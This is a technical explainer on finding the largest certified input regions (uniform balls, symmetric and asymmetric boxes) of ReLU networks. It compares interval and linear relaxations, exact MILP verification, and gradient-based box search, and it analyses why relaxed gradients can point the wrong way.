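# Searching for the largest certified input region of a neural network with approximate gradients

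## What is a certified input region, and when is it the largest?

A neural network that classifies images takes a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns a score for every class. It assigns the image to the class with the highest score. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within a small distance of the original but that the network assigns to a different class. In the paper's example, a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after noise too faint to see is added. Testing a network against known attacks doesn't show whether an untried one would succeed. A certified input region is a set of inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that the network assigns them all the same class, so no attack that stays within the region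 can change the classification.

Most work on finding large certified regions concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Every layer but the last then applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)=\max(0,\hat z)$ to each resulting number $\hat z$, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where some neuron's input $\hat z$ crosses zero.

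Suppose the network puts the original input $x$ in class $c$, correctly. At any input $x'$ the margin is the score of class $c$ minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x') = f_c(x') - \max_{j\neq c} f_j(x').$$

If the correct class scores 5.0 and two others score 3.2 and 1.1, the margin is 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8. A negative margin means the input is misclassified. The worst-case margin of a region is the smallest margin over all the inputs in it, and an input with that margin is a weakest point. The region is robust if its worst-case margin is positive. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen) calls the worst-case margin the "robustness level". Verifiers usually compute it one rival class at a time. They minimise the difference between the correct score and the rival's score over the region, repeat this for each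 rival, and check that every minimum is positive, as described in the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020).

Enlarging a region cannot raise its worst-case margin, because the larger region still contains every input of the smaller one. So if a region contains a misclassified input, enlarging it cannot make it certifiable.

### Balls and boxes

The simplest region is a uniform ball, which lets every input feature move by up to the same amount $\varepsilon$ in either direction. This ball is a cube, though other ways of measuring distance give round or diamond-shaped balls. The nearest misclassified input limits $\varepsilon$ for every feature, even if only a few features have to change to reach it. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) gives each feature its own half-width $\varepsilon_i$, so the region becomes a symmetric box in which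 feature $i$ ranges from $x_i-\varepsilon_i$ to $x_i+\varepsilon_i$.

A symmetric box extends equally far on both sides of the input in each dimension, so a limit on one side also applies to the other. Li, Ji and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, which introduced a system called Amoeba. Their example classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 0 up to 0.5 and 1 above it. Around the input 0.3, the largest symmetric region is [0.1, 0.5], because the boundary at 0.5 is 0.2 away on the right and symmetry imposes the same limit on the left. An asymmetric box has separate left and right bounds, so it can cover all of [0, 0.5].

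Boxes also suit inputs that are not images. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio et al., 2025) gives the example of networks that steer aircraft or drones, where each input is a sensor reading, such as a speed, distance or angle, with a physical meaning and its own plausible range. In language processing, a uniform ball around the numerical encoding of one sentence may contain no other valid sentence. A box can also hold some features fixed by giving them zero width, which covers the case in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) where only a chosen subset of features may change.

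### Maximal and maximum

A maximal region is a robust box that would include a misclassified input if any of its bounds moved outward. This condition does not apply to bounds already at the end of a feature's permitted range. An input usually has many maximal regions around it, and the maximum region is the largest of them under a chosen measure of size.

Suppose the possible inputs form a rectangle 10 wide and 6 high, with its lower left corner at (0, 0) and the original input at (1, 1). The network misclassifies only the inputs with a horizontal coordinate above 5 and a vertical coordinate above 2, so the correctly classified inputs form an L. Two maximal boxes contain the original input. The tall one fills the upright of the L and measures 5 by 6, and the flat one fills the foot and measures 10 by 2. Neither can grow without including misclassified inputs or leaving the rectangle. To get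 from the flat box to the tall one, a search would have to move the right-hand bound in from 10 to 5 before it could raise the top. The largest uniform ball, cut off at the edges of the rectangle, covers a 5 by 5 square, which is not a maximal box because its top could still be raised from 5 to 6.

Which of the two boxes is the maximum depends on the measure:

| | Tall box | Flat box |
|---|---|---|
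| Width × height | 5 × 6 | 10 × 2 |
| Sum of widths | 11 | 12 |
| Area | 30 | 20 |

The flat box has the larger sum of widths, but the tall one has the larger area. Volume is the product of the widths, so one very narrow side greatly reduces it however long the others are, whereas in a sum a long side can make up for a short one. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state the problem for a general norm of the widths and implement the sum. Liu and colleagues maximise volume by maximising $\sum_i \log \varepsilon_i$. This is the logarithm of the volume, so the same box maximises both, and it is numerically better behaved than a product of hundreds of small numbers. Amoeba uses the same objective, with the left and right bounds of each feature added together inside the logarithm.

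Volumes are hard to interpret in high dimensions. For an image of 784 pixels, making every half-width of a box 13% larger multiplies its volume by a factor on the order of $10^{42}$. Liu and colleagues therefore report the geometric mean of the half-widths, which is the half-width of a uniform ball with the same volume.

### What a verifier can prove

Robustness depends only on the network, while certification also depends on the verifier, the program that produces the proof. A sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a misclassified input. An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to certify a robust region. An exact verifier, also called "complete", correctly determines whether any region is robust, given enough time.

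Incomplete verifiers gain speed by replacing the network with a simpler relaxation that encloses it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the relaxation is sound if it never excludes a true activation, though it may add "fake activations". Anderson and colleagues explain that the minimum over a larger set containing the true outputs cannot exceed the minimum over the true outputs. The relaxed minimum, called the certified bound, is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If it is positive, the region is robust. If it is negative, the region may or may not be robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) counts robust inputs that loose bounds leave uncertified as false negatives.

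A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods differ. It has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, and its margin is $1+z_1-z_2$. Over the region from −1 to 1, the worst-case margin is 0.5, which occurs at every $x$ from 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. If the values entering a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, the values after multiplication by the weights $W$ and addition of the constants $b$ lie between

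$$W^+l+W^-u+b \quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b,$$

where $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The ReLU then acts on the two limits directly. The cost is four matrix-vector products per layer, about the same as running the network, and *TorchLean* (2026) still has the method as its fast baseline. In the small network it gives $z_1$ between 0 and 1 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1.5, hence a certified bound of 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The region is robust, but the method cannot show it. It has combined a $z_1$ that requires $x\le 0$ with a $z_2$ that requires $x=1$.

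Linear relaxation keeps track of how the neurons depend on the input. The only neurons that need approximating are the unstable ones, whose input $\hat z$ can be both negative and positive within the region; all others are already linear there. For an unstable neuron with $l<0<u$, three straight lines enclose the ReLU in a triangle:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le \frac{u}{u-l}(\hat z-l).$$

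The upper line runs from zero at $\hat z=l$ to $u$ at $\hat z=u$. Its gap above the true function is widest at $\hat z=0$, where it is $-ul/(u-l)$, and grows with the region because $l$ and $u$ move apart. In the small network, the triangles give a lower bound of 0.25 on the margin, which is enough to certify the region. This bound is attained at $x=0$ with $z_2=0.75$, although the real neuron gives 0.5 there. If the constant in the margin were 0.6 instead of 1, the true worst-case margin would be 0.1 but the triangle bound would be −0.15, so the region would be safe but not certified.

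Li and colleagues report that solving the linear program defined by these triangles takes several hours to several days for a single input on a typical network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Faster methods use one lower line per neuron instead of two, so they can compute the bounds layer by layer with matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues choose a lower line through the origin parallel to the upper one, which lowers the certified bound in the original small network to exactly 0, just short of a certificate. These bounds are not always tighter than those from interval arithmetic, because they allow negative ReLU outputs, which interval arithmetic rules out. Liu and colleagues therefore compute both at every layer and keep the tighter one.

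Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) removes the approximation. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, attach to each unstable neuron a switch $s$ that must be either 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge\hat z,\quad z\le u\,s,\quad z\le \hat z-l(1-s).$$

Setting $s=1$ forces $z=\hat z$, and setting $s=0$ forces $z=0$, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. Letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. A MILP solver finds both the true worst-case margin, which is 0.5 in the small network, and a weakest point.

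Exact verification can be slow because the problem is NP-complete and $k$ unstable neurons allow up to $2^k$ settings of the switches. Tjeng and colleagues could still handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most neurons were stable over the regions they checked. The leading exact verifiers now use branch-and-bound, which splits unstable neurons into their two cases and bounds each case with a relaxation. In the extended-track results of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the verifier α-β-CROWN solved every instance of several benchmarks but only 62.5% of the instances for vision transformers, a type of image network. Tjeng and colleagues note that an exact verifier that runs out of time behaves like an incomplete one. Rounding errors can also make supposedly exact verifiers unsound, as happened in two studies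 that Li and colleagues cite.

The largest certified region therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. For uniform balls, Li and colleagues report that the radius the full linear program can certify is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius an exact verifier can certify.

### What large regions are for

Certified regions can be used to compare networks. Liu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both in the ordinary way and on adversarial examples generated during training. For a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, replacing uniform balls with symmetric boxes raised the average half-width from 0.0309 to 0.0350 after ordinary training, and from 0.0507 to 0.1404 after adversarial training. For one image, the adversarially trained network tolerated changes of up to 0.4 in some pixels, four times the largest change used in its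 training. Liu and colleagues infer that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer features. But they measured certified boxes, so a difference between two networks may partly reflect how tightly the relaxation fits each one.

The individual half-widths are also informative. In a network adversarially trained to distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 7, Liu and colleagues found the narrowest intervals around the place where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and a 1 has nothing, which is also where a person would look. Boxes around different images had nearly the same proportions. The average cosine similarity between their half-widths was 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.75 for random vectors of the same length. This suggests that some features tolerate more change than others regardless of the image. Li, Ji and their co-authors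 used Amoeba's asymmetric boxes to explain predictions and to model stronger attacks. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024), which builds its regions from balls, adds choosing between models and designing reliable controllers to these uses.

### One number or many

Finding the largest uniform ball is easy with a verifier. The ball has one free number, its radius, and the worst-case margin never rises as the radius grows, so a single threshold separates robust radii from non-robust ones. Binary search finds this threshold by testing the radius in the middle of the range, then continuing in the upper half if the ball is robust and the lower half if it is not. Ten tests narrow the radius to about a thousandth of the initial range.

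A symmetric box in $d$ dimensions has $d$ free numbers and an asymmetric one has $2d$, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. Trying ten values for each bound would require $10^{1568}$ verifier calls. Extending the bounds one at a time, with a binary search for each, produces a maximal box if the verifier is exact, but which maximal box depends on the order in which the bounds are extended. In the L-shaped example, a search that starts from the point (1, 1) ends with the flat box if it moves the right-hand bound first and the tall box if it moves the top bound first.

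Knowing whether a whole box is robust does not show which bounds to tighten so that others can expand. To choose a direction for changing all $2d$ bounds at once, the search must estimate how much the worst-case margin changes as each bound moves. Liu and colleagues and Amoeba both compute this estimate from the certified bound of a relaxed network, whereas MaRVeL, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's system, computes it from weakest points that a MILP solver returns.

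## How does gradient search over a relaxed network work?

Liu and colleagues write the search for the largest symmetric box as an optimisation over its half-widths:

$$\min_{\varepsilon}\ -\sum_i\log\varepsilon_i\quad\text{such that}\quad f_c(x')-f_j(x')\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } x' \text{ in the box and all } j\ne c.$$

This maximises the volume, and the small positive constant $\delta$ rules out ties between classes. The constraint covers infinitely many inputs, and checking it exactly at every step of a search is too slow. Liu and colleagues therefore require the certified bound, rather than the worst-case margin, to reach $\delta$. Every box that meets this stricter requirement also meets the original one, but some robust boxes fail it, which is one reason the search can return a box smaller than the maximum region.

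The algorithm computes the certified bound of an initial box, differentiates that bound with respect to every half-width, and adjusts all the half-widths together. It repeats these steps many times. If the final box lacks a certificate, the algorithm shrinks it until it has one.

### From half-widths to a certified bound

For an unstable neuron with input limits $l<0<u$, Liu and colleagues' two parallel lines are:

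$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(\hat z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(\hat z-l).$$

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had already used this pair of lines to certify uniform balls in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. On small networks, their two methods certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact verifier Reluplex.

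Because the lines are parallel, the neuron's output equals $k\hat z+m$, where $k=u/(u-l)$ and $m$ is an unknown offset between 0 and $g=-ul/(u-l)$. A stable neuron has a slope of 0 or 1 and no offset. Substituting these expressions from one layer into the next turns any score or margin into a linear function of the changes $d_i$ to the input features and the offsets $m_r$ of the unstable neurons:

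$$a+\sum_i c_i d_i+\sum_r q_r m_r.$$

Each $d_i$ ranges from $-\varepsilon_i$ to $\varepsilon_i$, and each $m_r$ from 0 to $g_r$. Setting every term to its worst value gives the lower limit

$$a-\sum_i |c_i|\,\varepsilon_i+\sum_r \min(0,q_r)\,g_r.$$

The calculation has to proceed one layer at a time, because the lines for each layer depend on the limits $l$ and $u$ obtained from the layers before it.

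In the two-neuron network with margin $1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ and the region from −1 to 1, the first neuron has slope 0.5 and an offset $m_1$ of up to 0.5. The second has slope 0.75 and an offset $m_2$ of up to 0.375. The margin becomes $0.625-0.25x+m_1-m_2$, and its lowest value is 0, at $x=1$, $m_1=0$ and $m_2=0.375$.

Liu and colleagues describe this procedure as the verifier CROWN, except that the upper and lower lines must have the same slope. Because of the shared slope, it needs to keep only one list of matrices in memory, instead of the four that CROWN keeps.

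The alternative is interval arithmetic, which costs on the order of $Nn^2$ operations for $N$ layers of $n$ neurons, against $N^2n^3$ for the parallel lines. Liu and colleagues use two tiny networks to show why neither can replace the other. Suppose two input features start equal and each can change by up to $\varepsilon$, so their difference lies between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. With all weights set to 1 or −1, the two networks give:

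| Output | True range | Interval arithmetic | Parallel lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 0 to $2\varepsilon$ | 0 to $2\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 0 to $2\varepsilon$ | 0 to $4\varepsilon$ | 0 to $2\varepsilon$ |

The first network shows how the negative outputs that the lower line allows can loosen the bounds. In the second, the inputs to the two neurons always have opposite signs. Interval arithmetic ignores this, so its bounds allow both neurons to reach $2\varepsilon$ at once. With the parallel lines, the two sloping terms cancel and only the offsets remain.

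Liu and colleagues found that the lines tend to give tighter limits in wide layers, where more terms can cancel, while interval arithmetic tends to do better with larger boxes, thin layers and shallow networks. Keeping the tighter limits for each neuron in an early layer also tightens the limits in later layers, because a neuron's two lines are closer together when its input range is narrower.

### Differentiating the bound

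Every step of this calculation is an addition, a multiplication, a division or a choice between two numbers. The certified bound therefore has a derivative with respect to each half-width, except where a choice switches from one number to the other. The algorithm uses a subgradient at those points. When it has kept the tighter of two limits, it differentiates that one. Standard backpropagation can compute the whole gradient, but Liu and colleagues also give a recursion that computes the derivatives alongside the bounds, rather than after the last layer.

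Liu and colleagues need a formula for each line's slope so that they can differentiate it, which restricts their choice of lines. For activation functions other than ReLU, CROWN instead finds some slopes by numerical search.

A half-width affects the certified bound both by setting how far its feature can change and by moving $l$ and $u$ at neurons throughout the network, which alters the slopes and offsets of the lines. If the region in the two-neuron example extends from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, the certified bound is $0.5-\varepsilon/2$, so the relaxed gradient is −0.5. If the lines were held fixed at their positions for $\varepsilon=1$, the gradient would be only −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from their movement. The certified bound reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1$, although the true worst-case margin stays at 0.5 however far the region extends.

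### Trading one half-width against another

For each rival class $j$, Liu and colleagues compute $v_j$ by subtracting the upper bound on the rival's score and $\delta$ from the lower bound on the correct class's score. The box is certified if no $v_j$ is negative. Bounding the two scores separately loses some precision, because $v_j$ may combine a low correct score at one input with a high rival score at another.

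Gradient descent by itself has no way to enforce $v_j\ge 0$. One remedy is to add a penalty for negative values, but a finite penalty leaves the constraint slightly violated, and a huge one makes the calculation numerically unstable. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a multiplier $p_j\ge 0$ for each rival, which acts as a price on using up the margin. With a penalty strength $\rho$, the downhill direction for half-width $\varepsilon_i$ is

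$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_i}+\sum_j \max(0,\;p_j-\rho v_j)\,\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial \varepsilon_i}.$$

The first term comes from the volume and always pushes the half-width outwards, most strongly when the half-width is small. The second term usually pushes it inwards, because widening a feature's interval usually lowers $v_j$. How strongly it pushes depends on the relaxed gradient. After each round of descent, the method replaces $p_j$ by $\max(0,p_j-\rho v_j)$, so $p_j$ rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is satisfied with slack.

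Suppose a network with two features has the margin $2+4d_1+d_2$ near the original input. No neurons are unstable, so relaxation introduces no error, and the certified bound for a symmetric box with half-widths $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ is $2-4\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$. This example omits $\delta$ for simplicity. The largest uniform ball has half-widths of 0.4. There, with a multiplier of 1, the formula gives 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 for the first feature and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 for the second. The search therefore narrows the first and widens the second until the half-widths are 0.25 and 1. Each feature then uses half the margin, and the product of the half-widths has risen from 0.16 to 0.25.

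The multiplier also reduces the violation. With $\rho=10$ and a multiplier of zero, the first round of descent ends at a certified bound of about −0.095. After one update of the multiplier, the second round ends at about −0.004. The method can therefore keep $\rho$ moderate, although Liu and colleagues still let it increase between rounds.

The search also limits the length of the gradient at each step, because $1/\varepsilon_i$ becomes very large for small half-widths. To prevent negative half-widths, it optimises a variable $\zeta_i$ with $\varepsilon_i=\zeta_i^2$.

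### Shrinking until the certificate holds

The search can end with a box that narrowly fails certification, as in the example with −0.004. A final loop multiplies every half-width by 0.99, recomputes the bounds and repeats until no $v_j$ is negative. One pass is enough in the example, and Liu and colleagues report that very few are needed when $\rho$ is large. Each pass reduces the average half-width by only 1%, but for an image of 784 pixels it divides the box's volume by about 2,600.

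Apart from rounding errors, the output is sound even if the relaxed gradient is poor. The gradient only determines which box the algorithm tries. The loop then shrinks that box until bounds that hold for every input in it are high enough to certify it. Even random steps followed by the same loop would produce a certified box. Liu and colleagues suggest saving time by searching with fast approximate bounds that might be wrong, provided that strict bounds are used to decide when to stop shrinking.

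A poor gradient does make the final box smaller. The loop shrinks all half-widths in the same proportion, so it cannot correct the shape of a box. In the two-feature example, if the search stopped at half-widths of 0.5 and 0.5, the loop would shrink them to just under 0.4 and 0.4, which gives less than two-thirds of the best area. Only the first half-width was too large, but the loop would also shrink the second, which had room to grow.

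### How much larger the boxes were

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two-dimensional data, where they could draw the result. They scattered ten labelled points over a square, gave each of 10,000 more points the label of the nearest labelled point, and trained a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons on 90% of them. The symmetric boxes covered more area than the uniform balls, sometimes by allowing a wider range in one feature and a narrower range in the other. Liu and colleagues judged the boxes "reasonably tight", but Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen later disputed this with measurements on the same kind of data.

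The main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). Every network had three fully connected hidden layers. Liu and colleagues trained each architecture both in the ordinary way and on adversarial examples that changed pixels by up to 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then divided the average half-width of the symmetric boxes by that of the uniform balls:

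| Dataset | Neurons per hidden layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 1.18 | 2.43 |
| MNIST | 300 | 1.13 | 2.77 |
| MNIST | 500 | 1.13 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,024 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | 1,024 | 3.27 | 5.20 |

Adversarial training increased the ratio in every case. The two-feature example helps explain why. For a linear margin with one rival class, the best half-width for each feature is inversely proportional to the feature's influence on the margin, and the ratio in the table equals the arithmetic mean of these influences divided by their geometric mean. The ratio is 1 when all features have equal influence and grows as their influence becomes more unequal. In the example, with influences of 4 and 1, it is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25. Real networks are not linear, but Liu and colleagues explain the increase in a similar way. They say that after adversarial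 training, the decision boundary runs almost parallel to some feature axes, so those features can have wide intervals without narrowing the others much.

A box can be small even when the ratio is high. On SVHN after ordinary training, the average interval increased from 0.0022 to 0.0072, a ratio of 3.27. One brightness step of an eight-bit pixel is about 0.0078 on the same scale, so the average interval was still too small to reach the next storable value. Adversarial training raised the average to 0.0281, between three and four steps, but reduced the network's accuracy from 84.3% to 78.2%.

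Liu and colleagues calculated the balls and the boxes with the same relaxation, so the ratios measure how much a box gains from its more flexible shape. The ratios don't measure how much of the maximum region the search missed.

### Amoeba: separate left and right bounds

Amoeba, which Li and colleagues published online in 2021, keeps the structure of this algorithm but gives each feature a left extent $\varepsilon_i^-$ and a right extent $\varepsilon_i^+$. It minimises

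$$-\sum_i\log(\varepsilon_i^-+\varepsilon_i^+)$$

under the same kind of constraint, with the same augmented Lagrangian method and a final loop that shrinks both extents by the same factor. Setting $\varepsilon_i^-=\varepsilon_i^+$ gives the symmetric problem again.

The volume term pushes the two sides of a feature outwards equally, so only the relaxed gradient can tell them apart. At the first layer, the lower limit of the neurons' inputs is

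$$Wx+b-W^+\varepsilon^-+W^-\varepsilon^+.$$

Only the left extent of a feature with a positive weight lowers this limit, and only the right extent of a feature with a negative weight does. Later layers mix these effects, but the derivatives for the two sides generally remain different. In the example with margin $2+4d_1+d_2$, only decreases in the features reduce the margin. The right bounds could therefore extend to the end of the permitted range without affecting the certificate, whereas a symmetric box would force each right extent to equal the left one.

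Amoeba also handles convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Liu and colleagues explained how to rewrite such a layer as a fully connected one with mostly zero weights, but their experiments covered only fully connected networks. Li and colleagues work with the filter directly. To get the output's lower limit, they apply the positive part of the filter to the input's lower limits and the negative part to its upper limits.

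As Li and colleagues describe it, Amoeba's relaxation uses interval arithmetic throughout. They do not bound the ReLU with lines, and they neither mention CROWN nor cite the paper that introduced it. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, however, write that Amoeba relies on CROWN. They say the same of Liu and colleagues' method, which is close to how Liu and colleagues describe it themselves.

Some of Amoeba's results fit that description poorly. Interval arithmetic alone cannot certify any box that Liu and colleagues' combined bounds fail to certify, and it needs far fewer operations. Yet Li and colleagues report larger boxes than the symmetric method on every network, with slightly longer running times. Moving each side separately could explain the larger boxes, but the running times are harder to explain. Li and colleagues' code may have used linear bounds, although the paper does not confirm this.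 Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested the asymmetric method by extending Liu and colleagues' code, so their comparison may not reproduce the relaxation that Li and colleagues describe.

### What the asymmetric boxes gained

Li and colleagues tested five fully connected networks and three small convolutional networks on the same three image datasets, training each architecture both with and without adversarial training. For each dataset, they certified boxes around 2,000 correctly classified test images. Amoeba's regions had a larger average width than both the uniform balls and the symmetric boxes in all 16 cases.

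They single out an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, where Amoeba's average width was 1.41 times that of the uniform balls and 1.33 times that of the symmetric boxes. The symmetric boxes were thus only about 1.06 times as wide as the balls, close to the 1.05 that Liu and colleagues found on a larger network for the same dataset. Most of the gain on this network therefore came from letting the left and right widths differ.

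The extra computation was modest. Average running time rose from 1.41 to 1.51 seconds on the smallest MNIST network and from 4.01 to 4.79 seconds on the fully connected SVHN network. Running time hardly changed on the convolutional networks.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the narrow intervals mark pixels that an attacker can exploit. They took existing attacks and restricted them to the pixels with the narrowest certified intervals. For one attack on the convolutional MNIST network, which succeeded on every image in all three versions, the average change was:

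| Pixels open to attack | Pixels changed | Sum of changes | Euclidean size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 415 | 28.8 | 2.22 |
| Narrowest in symmetric boxes | 73 | 22.7 | 2.79 |
| Narrowest in Amoeba's boxes | 57 | 19.5 | 3.04 |

The restricted attacks changed far fewer pixels but changed each one more. Li and colleagues call them stronger because the sum of the changes fell, although their Euclidean size rose. The restriction often did not improve attacks that cap the change to any single pixel. The results still suggest that the boxes locate sensitive pixels, since the restricted attacks in the table succeeded while changing less than a fifth as many pixels as the unrestricted one.

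The two sides of an interval can also help explain a classification. If a pixel has much more room to brighten than to darken, the classification probably depends on that pixel being bright. A symmetric box cannot show this because it allows the same amount of change in both directions.

Li and colleagues dispute Liu and colleagues' finding that boxes around different images have nearly the same proportions. The earlier paper compared boxes by cosine similarity, which depends mainly on the widest intervals, whereas the important differences lie in the narrow ones. Li and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one pattern would have to move, and how far, to turn it into another. For the adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, the average cosine similarity between boxes was still 0.92, but the average Wasserstein distance was 0.057, more than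 the 0.045 between images of different digits. Adversarial training increased the distance between boxes on all three convolutional networks and reduced it on four of the five fully connected ones. Liu and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes the boxes more alike may therefore hold mainly for the kind of network they tested.

### Larger boxes, looser bounds

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds still become looser as the half-widths grow and the network gets deeper. As the search enlarges the box, the gap between the lines at unstable neurons widens and some stable neurons become unstable, which adds new offsets. Each further layer multiplies the existing offsets by its weights and adds offsets of its own. Liu and colleagues expect tighter bounds to yield larger certified regions.

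Li and colleagues likewise say the main obstacle to using Amoeba on larger networks, such as the deep image classifiers known as ResNets, is that it is hard to bound the output tightly. No network in either paper's certification experiments had more than four hidden layers.

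## Why can the relaxed gradient point the wrong way?

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen attribute the small boxes found by earlier methods to two faults. The relaxation's errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the search takes its gradient from the relaxed network instead of the real one. An exact verifier run at the end of the search would accept robust boxes that the relaxation rejects, but it would still start from whichever box the search had reached.

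Writing the certified bound $B$ of a box as its worst-case margin $M$ minus a gap $G$ separates the two faults:

$$B=M-G,\qquad \nabla B=\nabla M-\nabla G.$$

The relaxation is sound, so the gap between $M$ and $B$ is never negative. Its size determines whether a robust box gets a certificate. The search follows the relaxed gradient $\nabla B$ instead of the true gradient $\nabla M$, both taken with respect to the box's bounds. These gradients differ by exactly the gradient of the gap. A small gap can still change quickly as the bounds move, so it doesn't guarantee that the relaxed gradient is accurate.

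### A small gap with a steep slope

Some gaps don't change the search direction. A constant gap has no slope, however large it is, and a gap that grows along each feature in proportion to that feature's true effect only rescales the gradient. For example, if a relaxation doubled the margin lost per unit of every half-width, a search on a linear margin would find a box of the right shape but half the right size, which an exact verifier could then scale up.

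A made-up network with one input shows the opposite case, a tight bound with a bad gradient. Its margin is $1-1.5x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. (A neuron can supply the linear term because its input, $x+1$, is never negative on that range.) The margin has slope −1.5 when $x$ is negative and −0.5 when $x$ is positive. Over the region from −0.01 to 0.5, the worst-case margin is 0.75, at the right end. The parallel lines give a certified bound of 0.740, which is within 0.01 of the worst case.

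Moving the left bound outward doesn't lower the true margin here, because every input beyond it has a higher margin. In the relaxed gradient, the same move lowers the margin by 0.96 per unit, nearly twice as much as moving the right bound outward. A search that followed this gradient would therefore hold back the left bound, the only one it could extend without losing margin.

For a region from $-p$ to $q$, the gap in this network and its slopes are

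$$G=\frac{pq}{p+q},\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial p}=\frac{q^2}{(p+q)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial q}=\frac{p^2}{(p+q)^2}.$$

When the left bound first crosses zero and the neuron becomes unstable, the gap is still zero but its slope in $p$ is already 1. The gap's slopes in $p$ and $q$ depend only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, so shrinking the region towards zero in fixed proportion makes the gap vanish but leaves the error in the gradient unchanged. The error persists because the region always straddles the point where the neuron switches. If an input is away from all such points, no neuron is unstable in a small enough box around it, and the parallel lines and their gradient are exact there.

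The search cannot simply subtract the gap's slope from its gradient, because computing the gap requires the worst-case margin, which the relaxation was meant to avoid computing. Weng and colleagues proved a limit on fast methods in general: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest adversarial change to within a factor of $0.99\ln n$ on every ReLU network with $n$ neurons. Their proof measures a change by summing the absolute changes to each input coordinate, so it does not directly cover boxes.

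### What the true gradient looks like

The worst-case margin is a minimum over the region, and the bounds define the region itself. Differentiating is easier after a change of variables that keeps the set of candidates fixed. Let feature $i$ range from $x_i-p_i$ to $x_i+q_i$, and describe each input by how far along each interval it lies:

$$x'_i=x_i-p_i+t_i\,(p_i+q_i),\qquad 0\le t_i\le 1.$$

Now the minimum runs over the same cube of values $t$ for every box, and the bounds appear only in the function to be minimised. Envelope theorems, of which Danskin's is the version most common in work on adversarial examples, apply to problems of this form. Suppose there is a single weakest point and the margin is smooth around it. Then the derivative of the minimum equals the derivative of the margin with the weakest point's $t$ held fixed. As the bounds change, the best $t$ may change too, but this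 has no first-order effect because $t$ was already optimal. The result is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial q_i}=t_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},\qquad \frac{\partial M}{\partial p_i}=-(1-t_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},$$

with both right-hand sides evaluated at the weakest point.

If the weakest point lies at the right end of feature $i$'s interval, then $t_i=1$, so the right bound receives the whole derivative and the left bound receives zero. At the left end, the reverse holds. If the weakest point lies strictly inside the interval, both derivatives are zero, because the margin must be flat in that feature at that point or a neighbouring input would be weaker. So only the bounds on which the weakest point lies have a non-zero derivative. An asymmetric box around an MNIST image has 1,568 bounds, and at most 784 of them affect the worst-case margin to first order.

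The zeros don't require a smooth margin. If a unique weakest point does not touch a bound, every input on that side of the box has a margin strictly above the minimum, and by continuity so does every input just beyond it. Moving the bound slightly outward adds only those inputs, and moving it slightly inward removes only inputs that were not the weakest, so the worst-case margin stays the same either way.

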